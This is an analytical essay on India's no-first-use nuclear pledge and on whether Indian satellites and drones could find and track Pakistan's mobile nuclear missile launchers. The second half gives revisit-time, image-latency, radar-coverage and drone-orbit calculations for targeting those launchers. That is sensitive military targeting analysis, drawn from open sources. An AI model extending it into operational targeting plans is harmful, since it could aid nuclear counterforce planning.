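In 2012 a task force outside the government tried to keep the pledge while redefining it. P. R. Chari, a former defence ministry official, chaired the group, and its members included a former head of the Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear forces. The group returned to the promise not to "initiate" a nuclear strike, but said that initiation covered "the process leading up to the actual use" of a weapon by an adversary, including fitting warheads and deploying them with the intention of using them. Under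 this definition, India could fire in the first two situations in the table and still claim to have kept the pledge.

Joshi calls the definition "far-reaching to the point of absurdity". Pakistan might fit its warheads simply out of fear of losing them, and India would struggle to tell this apart from preparations to attack.

Lieutenant General B. S. Nagal wanted to replace the pledge with a policy of "ambiguity", partly because ambiguity would allow "decapitating and/or disarming strikes". He had headed the Strategic Forces Command from 2008 to 2011 and later worked under the national security adviser, but he had retired by the time he wrote *Checks and Balances* (2014). By Joshi's account, Nagal argued that a country that waits for the enemy to strike first may have too few weapons left to attack the enemy's remaining forces and would have to attack cities instead, which he saw as a moral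 dilemma. In a later article, *Nuclear No First Use Policy*, Nagal discussed pre-emption alongside launch on warning. Joshi judged in the Lowy Institute's *India's nuclear doctrine fog lifts* (2014) that India's ability to carry out a disarming strike was then close to nil.

In its 2014 election manifesto, Narendra Modi's party promised to "revise and update" India's nuclear doctrine, but Modi, then a candidate, soon said there was "no compromise" on no first use. That August, as prime minister, he said his government was not starting a review.

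Menon published his book *Choices* in 2016, two years after leaving office. In an extract, *No-First-Use Is a Useful Commitment to Make to Avoid Wasting Time*, he describes a "potential gray area". He writes that India might find it useful to strike first if a nuclear-armed opponent had declared that it would certainly use its weapons and India were certain that a launch was imminent. He adds that India's "present public nuclear doctrine" does not address this case. That claim is doubtful, since the 2003 summary limits nuclear weapons to retaliation.

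Menon sets demanding conditions, and in the same chapter he defends the pledge, calling a first-strike doctrine "surely destabilising". But his conditions might be easier to meet in a crisis than they look. Narang (2017) argues in *Beyond the Nuclear Threshold* that if India saw Nasr batteries moving towards a battlefield, its leaders would have to assume that Pakistan meant to fire them.

Menon also writes that if Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons, India would be free to make a "comprehensive first strike". Narang's prepared speech quoted this passage with added words in square brackets, which extended it to cases where Pakistani use was only imminent. Clary and Narang left those words out of their 2019 article. Without them, the passage describes retaliation, as Michael Krepon pointed out in *The Counterforce Compulsion in South Asia* (2017), written for the Stimson Center, a US think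 tank. Krepon was much more troubled by the "gray area", because a country that allows itself to pre-empt does not have a no-first-use policy.

In November 2016, Manohar Parrikar, then defence minister, asked, "Why should I bind myself?" He said this was his own thinking, and his ministry described it as a personal opinion. Menon replied in a television interview that a defence minister had no right to offer a personal opinion on this subject.

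In August 2019 another serving defence minister, Rajnath Singh, reaffirmed the pledge but suggested that it might not be permanent (Clary and Narang, 2019, *Why India wants to break its decades-old nuclear pledge*). Unlike Parrikar, he did not question the existing policy.

India has not changed its declared no-first-use policy since. Modi's remarks on nuclear blackmail in May 2025 were about retaliation for terrorism, not the first use of nuclear weapons. In July 2026 a writer for South Asian Voices still described the policy as unchanged, even though India may now have warheads at sea. Some Indian analysts continue to press for a new policy, for example in *India's NFU Stance Need to Change Amidst the Changing Strategic Landscape* (2025), a brief from the land warfare think tank CLAWS.

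### Why counterforce creates pressure to strike first

Counterforce targeting gives an advantage to the side that strikes first, because India cannot destroy a missile on the ground once Pakistan has fired it.

Suppose India could destroy 90 per cent of the Ghauri and Shaheen-II launchers that had not yet fired. If it attacked all 48 before any fired, about five would survive. If it waited until Pakistan had fired half of them, it might destroy 22 of the other 24, but with 24 missiles already fired and two launchers left, it would face about 26 missiles instead of five.

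Clary and Narang connect the qualifying statements with counterforce because an exception for imminent attack makes much more sense if India wants to disarm Pakistan than if it means only to destroy cities in return.

A counterforce strike does not have to be pre-emptive. India could plan a disarming strike for use only after Pakistan had fired a short-range Nasr missile, which would be consistent with the pledge. Such a plan would be unstable because it would tempt Pakistan to fire its longer-range missiles too, but governments sometimes adopt unstable plans.

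Inferring a counterforce plan from the statements is also risky. Joshi finds five kinds of argument against the pledge in Indian writing, and only one is about pre-empting an imminent attack. The others are about keeping up with other nuclear powers, appearing assertive, deterring chemical and biological attacks, and making opponents less certain about what India would do. Parrikar's remarks about unpredictability fit the last of these at least as well as a disarming strike. Nagal is the clearest example of an official who explicitly connected first use with counterforce.

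K. Subrahmanyam, a strategist who helped shape India's nuclear policy, thought pre-emption was a mistake even when an attack seemed certain. The enemy might still change its mind, but if India struck first, it would retaliate with whatever weapons it had left. Rajagopalan (2016), in *India's Nuclear Doctrine Debate*, considers this the most important argument against pre-emption, but notes that Subrahmanyam did not address whether striking first might make the retaliation less deadly. An Indian leader would therefore have to weigh the chance that the enemy would not attack against the hope that striking first would reduce the number of missiles India faced.

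### How much weight the statements deserve

The most common objection is that personal views are not policy. Most of the detailed arguments for pre-emption came from people who had retired or worked outside government. Governments kept the pledge when they had to decide on it in 2003 and 2014. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) added that India would have to modify its nuclear forces significantly to make pre-emption credible. Tanvi Kulkarni, replying to Narang in 2017, argued that a real change of policy should appear in a revised doctrine.

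Clary and Narang answer that India would gain little from announcing a change, because it could quietly reinterpret the existing doctrine and avoid the diplomatic damage. This is possible, especially as the full doctrine is secret, but it makes their claim hard to disprove, since they could treat an official reaffirmation as consistent with a hidden exception. The statements show that people with access to India's nuclear planning took pre-emption seriously, but not that a prime minister approved it.

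Some analysts doubt that the pledge matters much. Bharat Karnad, an Indian analyst who has long opposed it, points out that nobody can design a nuclear weapon that works only for retaliation. Rajesh Basrur, who supports a restrained nuclear policy, agrees that no country can rely on another's promise. He observed that India and Pakistan kept their weapons in much the same way in peacetime, although only India had made the pledge.

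A sincere pledge can still affect what a country builds and how it trains. Manpreet Sethi argues that no first use spares India the expense of keeping forces on high alert. If India now keeps some missiles ready to fire, it saves less, and outsiders have less evidence that the pledge restrains it.

India might also cast doubt on the pledge without planning to break it. A Pakistani commander who thinks India might fire first may be more reluctant to move Nasr launchers towards the front. Ruhee Neog, an Indian analyst, suggested that the ambiguity could even be a ploy to make Pakistan spend money on nuclear rather than conventional forces, though she thought it was not working for India. Narang argued in 2011 that a threat of first use can deter only if the opponent knows about it. Public hints from former officials would be an easy way to make Pakistan aware of such a threat, but they could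 also persuade it to prepare for an attack that India never intended.

### Why Pakistan discounts the pledge and refuses to make its own

Pakistan's Foreign Office dismissed India's pledge in response to Parrikar's remarks. According to Sundaram and Ramana, the Pakistani view is that nobody can verify the promise and that it "amounts to nothing". Naeem Salik, a former director in Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, has called the pledge "watered down" because of its exception for chemical and biological attacks. Sultan (2018) adds in *India's Nuclear Doctrine* that statements by senior Indians have made the country's intentions harder to interpret.

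These are reasonable grounds for caution, although Pakistan also has an interest in dismissing a promise that makes India look more responsible. Indian strategists are just as sceptical of China's no-first-use pledge, which dates from 1964, yet Sundaram and Ramana point out that India tells its neighbours to trust its own.

Pakistan has rejected a no-first-use pledge of its own. India's conventional forces are stronger, so Pakistan relies on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter an invasion as well as a nuclear attack. Promising not to use them first would defeat the main purpose of the Nasr.

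Pakistani planners therefore assume that either country might fire first, and they pay close attention to whether India could find their missiles. In 2017 the Pakistani analyst Saima Sial singled out India's growing space cooperation with the United States as something Pakistan should monitor.

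## What India's satellites can see in Pakistan, and how often

Before India could attack a mobile missile launcher, it would have to detect a vehicle and recognise it as a launcher rather than, say, a fuel tanker. One good satellite image may be enough for both. If the launcher was moving, India would also have to follow it until a weapon arrived, which takes many observations, close enough together that analysts do not confuse the launcher with other traffic.

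### Resolution, night, cloud and camouflage

An image's resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table assumes a launcher 15 metres long and 3 metres wide. The examples of what analysts can make out come mainly from Clary and Narang.

| Resolution | Pixels covering the launcher | Optical image | Radar image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | About 5 | Whether support vehicles are present at a missile base | A bright spot that might be any large metal object |
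| 1 m | About 45 | The size and outline of a large vehicle | Whether a launcher is present at a known site |
| 0.3 m | About 500 | The type of missile, or a truck's spare tyre | The type of fighter aircraft (at 0.25 m) |

India's best satellite images in 2003 had a resolution of about 6 metres, which is enough to find a hangar but almost useless for finding a vehicle. By 2018 India had at least six satellites with resolutions between 0.6 and 1 metre. Cartosat-3, launched in 2019, has a resolution of about 0.3 metres.

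Ordinary cameras are mostly useless at night or through thick cloud. Clary and Narang note that when only a few commercial satellites took sharp pictures, cloud could mean waiting a week or two for a usable image. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can produce images at night and through cloud by sending out its own radio pulses and recording the echoes. But a radar image is harder to interpret than a photograph of the same resolution, because it shows how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves rather than how they look to the eye.

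Camouflage nets can break up a launcher's outline in a photograph, and some also scatter radar. Imaging satellites cannot see a launcher inside a tunnel, and a solid roof or dense trees hide one nearly as well. Hyperspectral cameras, which split light into many narrow bands, can sometimes tell a green net from living leaves. India tried to launch one for military use in January 2026, but the rocket failed.

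### The satellites India has

Published counts of India's military satellites vary widely. *India plans to spend $3 billion on space* (Arthur, 2024) cites a count of 26 by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, compared with 245 for China. That count covers all military satellites, including communications satellites. *52 spy satellites to become eyes on the border* (Kerala Kaumudi, 2025) counts only spy satellites and lists 12, from the Cartosat, RISAT, Microsat and EMISAT series.

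Even 12 is probably too high a count of imaging satellites. EMISAT collects electronic signals rather than images, and India destroyed one of the Microsats, Microsat-R, in its 2019 anti-satellite test.

Official programme lists don't reliably show which satellites are working either. SP's Aviation names four satellites under the first phase of the Space-Based Surveillance programme, begun in 2001, and six under the second, begun in 2013. One of the first four, the radar satellite RISAT-2, fell back to Earth in 2022.

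The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), the national space agency, also runs a series of Earth observation satellites whose names begin with EOS. Many have both civilian and military uses. The table draws partly on a list of these satellites in The Space Review's *ISRO’s comeback with the successful launch of EOS-05* (2026).

| Satellite | Sensor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cartosat-2 series and Cartosat-3 | Cameras, about 0.65 m and 0.3 m | Launched; India does not say how many still work |
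| RISAT-2B | X-band radar | Launched; in use in May 2025 |
| EOS-01 | Radar | Working in September 2026 |
| EOS-04 (RISAT-1A) | C-band radar | Working in September 2026 |
| EMISAT | Receiver for electronic signals | Launched; in the mid-2025 count |
| EOS-05 | Camera, about 42 m | Launched in September 2026 towards geostationary orbit |
| EOS-09 (RISAT-1B) | C-band radar | Lost at launch, May 2025 |
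| EOS-N1 | Hyperspectral camera | Lost at launch, January 2026 |
| Space-Based Surveillance Phase III | 52 satellites of several kinds | Approved; no known launches |

India's radar satellites suit different tasks. In The Week's *ISRO EOS-09 mission failure* (2025), the space analyst Girish Linganna explains that RISAT-2B's X-band radar takes sharper images for military surveillance. EOS-04's C-band radar uses a longer wavelength, which is better for broad surveys of crops and water. EOS-04 can stand in for the lost EOS-09, but Linganna doubts it can provide images as often as planned.

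Signals satellites such as EMISAT can help locate an air-defence radar near a missile base, because the radar has to transmit to work. They are much less useful for finding a launcher whose crew keeps its radio off. According to IANS's *Govt signs Rs 64 crore deal with Astrome for AI-enabled intelligence satellite* (2026), in November the government agreed to spend 640.5 million rupees developing a constellation of electronic-intelligence satellites, which is not yet in orbit.

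Private imaging satellites have had problems too. In May 2026, the Indian company GalaxEye launched a satellite with both a camera and a radar. IANS's *GalaxEye plans two new OptoSAR satellites after Mission Drishti* (2026) reports that radiation from a solar storm probably affected a critical onboard system. GalaxEye plans to launch two more satellites within 24 months.

EOS-05's advantage is that a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch the same region all day. But at that distance its resolution is only 42 metres per pixel, so three launchers parked end to end would barely span one pixel. The same camera at 500 km would have a resolution of about 0.6 metres. EOS-05 could still help by showing where the sky is clear enough for other satellites to take photographs.

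### Space-Based Surveillance Phase III

India's Cabinet Committee on Security approved the third phase of the surveillance programme, SBS-III, in October 2024. The plan is for 52 satellites by 2029 at a cost of 269.68 billion rupees, or about $3.2 billion at 2024 exchange rates. According to Herald Goa's *India to launch 52 surveillance satellites by 2029 in defense space push*, ISRO will launch 21 of them, and three private companies will build and deploy the other 31. Organiser's *India to launch 52 defence satellites by 2029* (2025) reports that the military's Defence Space Agency leads the programme.

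The 52 satellites may not all take pictures. The Diplomat's *India’s New Space-Based Spy Network* (2025) describes a mix of surveillance and communication satellites in low and geostationary orbits. An official quoted in The Mirror Asia's *India fast-tracks border surveillance satellites* (2025) promised a new generation of radar imaging and said the satellites would use AI to make "smarter decisions". That could mean something as simple as software that discards cloudy photographs before the satellite sends the rest to the ground.

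The SBS-III launch schedule has changed more than once. The first batch was originally due in 2027–2028, according to the EurAsian Times, but officials wanted to bring it forward to the end of 2026. Other reports gave April 2026 for the first launch. By early December 2026, India had not announced any SBS-III launches.

One reason to doubt the schedule is that the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV), the rocket that has carried many of India's observation satellites, failed on two consecutive flights. The first, on 18 May 2025, carried EOS-09, and the second, on 12 January 2026, carried EOS-N1. Both failures involved the third stage. The Space Review's *The PSLV-C62 failure marks a setback for India’s space ambitions* (2026) counts five failures, including these two, in 64 PSLV launches since 1993. ISRO had not published its report on the first failure before the second launch.

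The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported an estimate that replacing the satellites lost on those flights would take two to three years, and warned that the rocket's problems could affect SBS-III. ISRO changed the third stage's nozzle and seals and tested the stage on the ground on 12 November, according to Jspace News' *ISRO completes static test of strengthened PSLV third stage* (2026). ISRO plans to launch the rocket again in early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *India eyes early-2027 launch of PSLV workhorse rocket after two failures* (2026).

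The plan is still possible despite the PSLV's failures, because India has other ways to launch the satellites. ISRO's larger GSLV launched EOS-05 in September and a navigation satellite in October (Rajasekhar 2026, *ISRO Overcomes NVS-02 Setback, Puts NavIC Expansion Back on Track*). Kerala Kaumudi reports that the SBS-III satellites will weigh between 10 and 500 kg, so India's Small Satellite Launch Vehicle could carry them. Private companies could also pay for foreign launches, as GalaxEye did.

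Even so, completing all 52 by 2029 looks optimistic. ISRO took five years to replace EOS-03, an imaging satellite it lost in 2021. The new satellites will also work for only six years, so once the fleet is complete India will need to replace eight or nine a year.

### How often a satellite passes

A satellite 500 km up circles the Earth about 15 times a day. The Earth turns beneath it, so each orbit crosses Pakistan's latitude at a different longitude, and most orbits miss Pakistan. The revisit time, which is the time between two useful observations of the same place, depends on the orbit, how far to the side the satellite can look, and how many satellites are used.

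Suppose a satellite can tilt about 30 degrees to either side. It can then photograph a target anywhere within 300 km of its path, a strip 600 km wide. The circle around the Earth at 30 degrees north, which runs through the middle of Pakistan, is about 34,700 km long. If the satellite is in a near-polar orbit, the average number of daylight passes within reach of one Pakistani base is:

15 × 600 ÷ 34,700 = 0.26 a day, or one pass every 3.9 days

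Science India gives a revisit time of up to four days for Cartosat-2C, which fits this result well. A radar satellite in the same orbit can also use its night-time passes, so it has twice as many chances, about 0.52 a day.

The direction of a satellite's orbit also affects how often it passes over Pakistan. India put RISAT-2B and EOS-01 into orbits that stay within about 37 degrees of the equator. They cross Pakistan at a slant, so their strips cover more of the circle of latitude, and each satellite makes about 1.3 passes a day. But they cannot see places much further north, including most of Russia.

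The comparison below assumes that India now has eight working camera satellites and the three radar satellites in the earlier table. For the planned fleet, it assumes that 40 of the 52 satellites take images from low orbit, 20 with cameras and 20 with radar, and that today's satellites have retired. India has not published the real mix.

| Type and orbit | Passes a day for each satellite | Today: satellites | Today: passes a day | Planned: satellites | Planned: passes a day |
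|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, near-polar | 0.26 | 8 | 2.1 | 20 | 5.2 |
| Radar, near-polar | 0.52 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Radar, 37 degrees | 1.3 | 2 | 2.6 | 10 | 13.0 |
| Total | | 11 | 5.2 | 40 | 23.4 |

The average gap between passes would fall from about four and a half hours to about one hour. At night or under cloud, when only radar is useful, it would fall from nearly eight hours to about 80 minutes. If only 20 of the new satellites took images, in the same proportions, the overall gap would be about two hours.

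These are averages, and real passes are unevenly spaced. If they fell at random, about one gap in seven would be more than twice the average length, or over nine hours for today's fleet. Pakistan can also calculate when known satellites will pass and move its launchers between passes. That would be much harder with 23 passes a day than with five.

A satellite also photographs only part of the area within its reach on each pass. A high-resolution camera's swath, the strip it photographs, is often only 10 to 16 km wide. A strip 10 km wide and 1,000 km long would cover just over 1 per cent of Pakistan. Operators can aim the camera at a known garrison, but they would usually have to guess where to look for a launcher that had left it.

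### How old the image is

A commander who asks for a satellite image has to wait while staff choose the target and send instructions to the satellite, a step called tasking. The satellite then has to come within view of the target, take the image and send it to a ground station. Finally, analysts study the image and report what they find.

India does not publish how long tasking, transmission and analysis take, so the times below for these steps are assumptions, chosen to be fairly favourable to the planned fleet. The waits for a pass come from the calculation above.

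| Step | Today | Planned fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Average wait for a pass | 4 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Transmission to the ground | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Analysis and report | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Total time from request to report | 7 hours 45 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Age of the image when the commander sees it | 1 hour 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

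Tasking a satellite and waiting for its pass delay the image but do not make it older, because both happen before the satellite takes it. After the image arrives, it keeps ageing until the next one replaces it. By then, an image from today's fleet would be nearly six hours old on average, and one from the planned fleet would be about 80 minutes old.

India plans to link its new satellites so they can pass data to one another and depend less on ground stations, according to Cape Argus (2026). This may help less over Pakistan than over more distant places. A satellite 500 km up is above the horizon for ground stations as far as 2,400 km away, so it could often send images to India while still over Pakistan. The links would be more useful for giving a satellite new instructions before it came within range of an Indian station.

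Faster analysis would shorten the time from request to report, but even if software could analyse the planned fleet's images instantly, that time would still be 1 hour 35 minutes. To shorten the wait for a satellite to pass overhead, India needs more satellites or better orbits.

### Fixed bases and moving launchers

These delays matter little for a fixed base. If cloud hides a garrison today, a satellite can photograph it tomorrow in the same place. Analysts can compare images taken over several years to see when workers dug a tunnel or built a new garage. They can also learn what normal activity looks like, so they might infer from missing support vehicles that launchers have left.

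Clary and Narang report that a former Indian military imagery analyst wrote in 2017 that "Nothing can be hidden from satellite imagery". The analyst was writing about a suspected nuclear storage site with tunnels in Balochistan. The discovery shows that satellites are good at finding large, fixed construction projects, but it is not evidence that they can find a mobile launcher parked under trees.

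Even with the planned fleet, a commander would see an image 20 minutes after it was taken. In that time, a launcher driving at 30 km/h would travel 10 km, and the area India had to search would keep growing. The image would therefore show where a moving launcher had been more reliably than where to aim a missile.

Some radar satellites can detect movement directly. A moving vehicle slightly changes the frequency of the radar echo, and software can use that change to distinguish the vehicle from the ground and estimate its speed. This technique, called ground moving target indication, could alert India to a convoy leaving a garrison. Another satellite could then take a sharper image to check whether the convoy included a launcher.

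Clary and Narang point out that satellites pass over too quickly to make full use of this technique. If each satellite could watch a road for five minutes, India would need 288 perfectly timed passes a day to watch it continuously. That is about 12 times the number the planned fleet would provide in the example above, even if all its satellites had suitable radar.

The U.S. Space Force has ordered 18 rocket launches for $1.6 billion to support a related programme for sensing and targeting from space, which includes tracking aircraft. The launches alone cost half as much as India has approved for all of SBS-III. Tracking trucks is a different task, so this is only a rough guide to what India would need. Even continuous radar coverage would not fully solve the problem, because a parked launcher no longer produces the change in frequency that made it stand out.

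## Indian drones and surveillance aircraft over and near Pakistan

A drone can circle above a road in Pakistan for a day or more, while a satellite in low orbit can watch it for only a few minutes before passing out of view. If a launcher leaves its garrison, the drone's operators can follow it to its hiding place instead of searching for it afterwards. But the drone has to get there and survive, and it would have to fly in Pakistani airspace to watch many of the country's missile garrisons.

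### How radar picks out a launcher

An aircraft that stays in one area can make full use of ground moving target indication, a radar technique for detecting moving vehicles. The operator sees each vehicle as a dot on a map that shows its position and rough speed, but usually needs a closer image to identify it.

Clary and Narang describe how the same radar could produce a detailed image of a launcher as it drives. When the radar shows a vehicle leaving a suspected nuclear storage site, the operator switches to a mode called inverse synthetic aperture. Ordinary synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the aircraft's own movement and blurs anything moving on the ground. The inverse mode uses the vehicle's movement instead. Citing a 2001 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Clary and Narang add that a modern radar could probably tell a large launcher from ordinary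 trucks even in traffic.

The radar detects only movement towards or away from the aircraft. If a launcher drives at 30 km/h along a road at 80 degrees to the radar's line of sight, its distance from the aircraft changes at only about 5 km/h. That may be too slow to stand out from the ground, in which case the launcher's dot disappears from the display. The dot comes back as the aircraft circles and the angle changes, but on a busy road the operator may not be sure that it is the same vehicle. If the dot disappears because the launcher has stopped, the operator can immediately take an image of its last position, which a satellite usually can't do. The image won't help if the crew has driven into a tunnel.

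### Looking into Pakistan from Indian airspace

India could avoid most of the danger by keeping its aircraft on its own side of the border. It plans to buy three business jets for this kind of work, called ISTAR aircraft (for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). Anil Khosla, a former vice chief of the Indian Air Force, writes in EurAsian Times' *New ‘STAR’ Of IAF! India OKs “Super Spy” Aircraft For Air Force* that each jet's radar is required to detect moving vehicles at least 150 km away and image the ground at least 200 km away.

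A jet patrolling 50 km inside India, to stay further from Pakistani missiles, could detect moving vehicles up to 100 km inside Pakistan. That area would include the garrisons at Gujranwala and Pano Aqil, but not those at Akro and Khuzdar, which are further from the border.

Hills, trees and buildings would hide some of the roads within range. A radar at a height of 12 km looks down at a vehicle 150 km away at an angle of only about 4 degrees. A ridge 100 metres high then hides about 1.4 km of ground behind it, and a row of trees 10 metres high hides about 140 metres. If the aircraft were 30 km away, the angle would be 22 degrees and the same ridge would hide about 250 metres. The flat plains of Punjab and Sindh suit a distant radar much better than the mountains around Khuzdar.

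A higher aircraft would see more, and India wants an unmanned airship that can stay for long periods in the stratosphere, 20 to 30 km up. The ridge would hide about 800 metres of ground behind it from an airship 20 km up and 150 km away. EurAsian Times reported a successful trial of an Indian stratospheric airship during the tensions with Pakistan in 2025. But in July 2026 the air force was still looking for companies to develop a prototype of its surveillance version, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *Airship-based High Altitude Pseudo Satellite (AS-HAPS)* (2026).

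### India's fleet and orders

In 2003 India's surveillance drones could not reach most of Balochistan. The Israeli Searcher had a range of 300 km, and the Indian Nishant, with a range of 160 km, flew low enough to be an easy target. The Israeli Heron, which India began to use that year, can operate up to 1,000 km away. Its operators can control it over any part of Pakistan with a satellite link.

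The table gives approximate figures for the main types. India has not published the range of its drones' radars, but radars small enough for a drone typically reach tens of kilometres.

| Aircraft | Endurance | Altitude | Sensors | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 18 hours | 6 km | Mainly cameras | Navy retired its Searchers in December 2024 |
| Heron Mk I | Over 24 hours | 9 km | Cameras and radar | In service |
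| Heron Mk II | 45 hours | 10.7 km | Long-range cameras, radar and signals receivers | In service, with more ordered after May 2025 |
| MQ-9B | 30–40 hours | Over 12 km | Cameras and radar | Navy leases a few; 31 on order |
| Archer-NG | 18 hours | Over 9 km | Surveillance sensors, with weapons planned | In development |
| ISTAR jet | At least 8 hours | At least 12 km | Radar: 150 km for moving vehicles, 200 km for images | Approved in July 2025, not yet delivered |
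| Phalcon and Netra | Several hours, longer if refuelled in the air | 9–10 km | Phalcon radar detects aircraft at 400 km; Netra also collects signals | Three of each in service |

The Heron Mk II is India's most useful existing drone for watching Pakistan, but the size of the fleet is unclear. Kadidal (2022) estimated the first delivery at 10 aircraft for the army and air force. Majumdar and Kadidal later reported in *Indian Air Force inducts Heron Mk II* that the air force had put four into service in its northern sector, which borders both Pakistan and China. Israeli industry sources quoted in ThePrint's *After Op Sindoor, India goes in for more Heron Mk IIs* said that all three services ordered more under emergency rules after the May 2025 conflict, but did not give numbers.

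The American MQ-9B will add much more surveillance capacity, but probably not until 2029 or later. India signed a contract for 31 in October 2024, with 15 for the navy and eight each for the army and air force. WebJosh's *MQ-9B armed UAVs to be delivered by 2030* cites defence officials who expect deliveries to run from January 2029 to September 2030. In August 2026 the navy agreed to lease two more, which will bring its leased fleet to four. StratPost's *India Leases Two MQ-9B Sea Guardians* (2026) reports that the navy uses its present pair to watch the Indian Ocean from a base in Tamil Nadu, in the far south. The pair therefore adds little to surveillance of Pakistan's garrisons.

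India has been slow to develop its own drones. Rana (2026), in *Explained*, reports that an earlier design, TAPAS, reached about 28,000 feet and flew for about 18 hours, short of the required 30,000 feet and 24 hours, and that India dropped it as a priority programme in January 2024. Its successor, the Archer-NG, is also expected to fly for about 18 hours, according to The Week's *India's surveillance specialist Archer-NG UAVs to become tank and jet killer* (2026). The armed forces also plan to buy 87 medium-altitude drones but were still choosing between bidders in August.

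The Phalcon and Netra use their large radars to find aircraft, missiles and ships rather than trucks. They could help an attack on Pakistan's missiles by directing Indian fighters and warning of Pakistani ones. *Netra's Final Operational Clearance* (Minhas, 2026) also lists signals intelligence among the Netra's roles, so it might detect a launcher crew's radio transmissions. India's foreign intelligence agency flies surveillance aircraft too, according to Livefist's *India’s $3-billion ISTAR Takes Shape, MoD Clearance This Year* (2021).

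India has only six of these radar aircraft, but analysts cited by Minhas think it needs at least 18. The government has cleared the purchase of six improved Netras and approved another six on larger Airbus A321s, which it expects from 2033.

### Following every launcher that leaves

Clary and Narang suggest that a single Indian drone might circle over a large storage complex and track every launcher that came out. They think that if Pakistan tried to stop it by placing anti-aircraft missiles near a secret storage site, or by having fighters patrol over an otherwise empty area, it could reveal the site.

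Air defences could reveal a secret site, but they would reveal little about the garrisons that Kristensen and colleagues have already described in public. The defences also don't have to be next to the site. In 2021 Pakistan's army introduced the HQ-9/P, a Chinese anti-aircraft missile that it said could hit aircraft more than 100 km away. Fighters could also wait at their normal bases until ground radar detected the drone. A fighter flying at 900 km/h would cover 150 km in 10 minutes, while a drone flying at perhaps 200 km/h would cover 33 km.

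A Heron drone was safer over Pakistan in 2018, when only fighters and a few Chinese-made missile systems could threaten it, than it is now. China has since offered Pakistan the KJ-500, according to South Asian Voices. This radar aircraft would make drones easier to find where ground radar coverage is poor.

Pakistan could also try to jam the drone's radar, its satellite navigation or its link to the operator. The satellite link is hard to jam from the ground because the drone's antenna points upwards. But if jamming did break the link, the drone might fly home automatically, which would end the surveillance without Pakistan firing a missile. Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) suggests that the ability to jam an opponent's networks may matter as much in the next conflict as destroying targets.

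Timing is a more basic problem. A drone has to be in place before the launchers leave their garrisons, and Pakistan would probably move them early in a crisis, before any fighting. India would therefore have to send drones deep into Pakistan while the two countries were still at peace and Pakistan's air defences were intact. Pakistan could shoot the drones down without starting a war, and it might treat their arrival over its missile garrisons as a sign that an attack was coming.

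### How many aircraft one orbit needs

To keep one drone over a target all the time, India would need others on the way there, on the way back and on the ground for servicing. The number of aircraft is:

(flight time + time on the ground) ÷ (time over the target × share of aircraft fit to fly)

Suppose a Heron Mk II flies from a base 500 km from the garrison. At 200 km/h the round trip takes 5 hours. If it keeps 4 of its 45 hours of fuel in reserve, it has 41 hours of flight, including 36 over the target. With 12 hours for servicing and 70 per cent of the fleet fit to fly, the calculation is:

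(41 + 12) ÷ (36 × 0.7) = 2.1 aircraft

The table repeats this for other aircraft. The endurance figures are published, with the lower figure used for the MQ-9B. The other figures are assumptions. The ISTAR jet patrols inside India, so its journey is shorter.

| Aircraft | Endurance (hours) | Reserve | Travel there and back | Time over or near target | Time on the ground | Aircraft for one orbit |
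|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron Mk II | 45 | 4 | 5 | 36 | 12 | 2.1 |
| MQ-9B | 30 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Archer-NG | 18 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 4.1 |
| ISTAR jet | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4.3 |

India could keep one aircraft on patrol around the clock, at least with long-endurance drones. Its three planned ISTAR jets could cover one patrol area for only about 17 hours a day. Khosla expects delivery within 60 months of a contract, so even if India signed one at the end of 2026, the last jet might not arrive until late 2031.

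Watching all eight or nine of Pakistan's suspected missile garrisons would take many more aircraft. Nine continuous orbits would need 19 Heron Mk IIs, and the 16 MQ-9Bs meant for the army and air force could sustain only six orbits. India also wants drones for its border with China, which is why the army and air force first bought the Heron Mk II.

India would need still more drones once the launchers left their garrisons. One radar might follow several groups of vehicles while they remained close together. But if each garrison's launchers left in three groups and took different roads, India could need 27 orbits and 57 Herons to track them all.

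India could lose track of a mobile launcher during any gap in coverage. If Pakistan shot down a Heron, a replacement from the same base would take two and a half hours to arrive. A launcher moving at 30 km/h could drive 75 km in that time. According to ThePrint, Pakistan exploited such a gap on 27 February 2019, when it timed its air raid to coincide with a changeover of India's airborne radar aircraft.

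Accidents would cause gaps as well. Naval News' *Indian Navy Leases Two Additional MQ-9B SeaGuardian UAVs* describes three losses between September 2024 and July 2026, none involving enemy fire: a leased MQ-9B, a Hermes 900 that the manufacturer was testing before delivery to the navy, and another Hermes 900 on a training flight.

### Drone losses in May 2025 and other wars

Many of the drones that Pakistan claimed to have shot down in May 2025 were Israeli-made Harops, which are attack drones rather than surveillance aircraft. By 9 May Pakistani officials put the number of Harops at 77. A Harop circles until it finds a target and then destroys itself by diving into it, so India expects to lose every one it uses in an attack. Pakistan's count, even if accurate, is therefore little evidence of how long a Heron surveillance drone could survive at high altitude.

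There is less evidence about surveillance drones. ThePrint reports that an Indian-operated drone entered Pakistani airspace on 7 May and filmed missile strikes, including some in Punjab. It does not give the type of drone, how far it flew into Pakistan or how long it stayed. Pakistan's military said it shot down a Heron the same day, but India did not confirm this. The flight ThePrint describes shows that a drone could get in during a surprise attack, when Pakistani forces had much else to deal with, but following launchers for days would be much harder.

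Other recent wars suggest that large surveillance drones are vulnerable to even modest air defences. US officials said that Yemen's Houthi movement shot down seven American MQ-9 Reapers, close relatives of the MQ-9B, in less than six weeks in March and April 2025. The Houthis had no modern fighters, and their air defences were much weaker than Pakistan's. In June 2025 Israel kept drones over western Iran to hunt for missile launchers after its aircraft had destroyed many of the air defences there, but Iran still shot some of the drones down.

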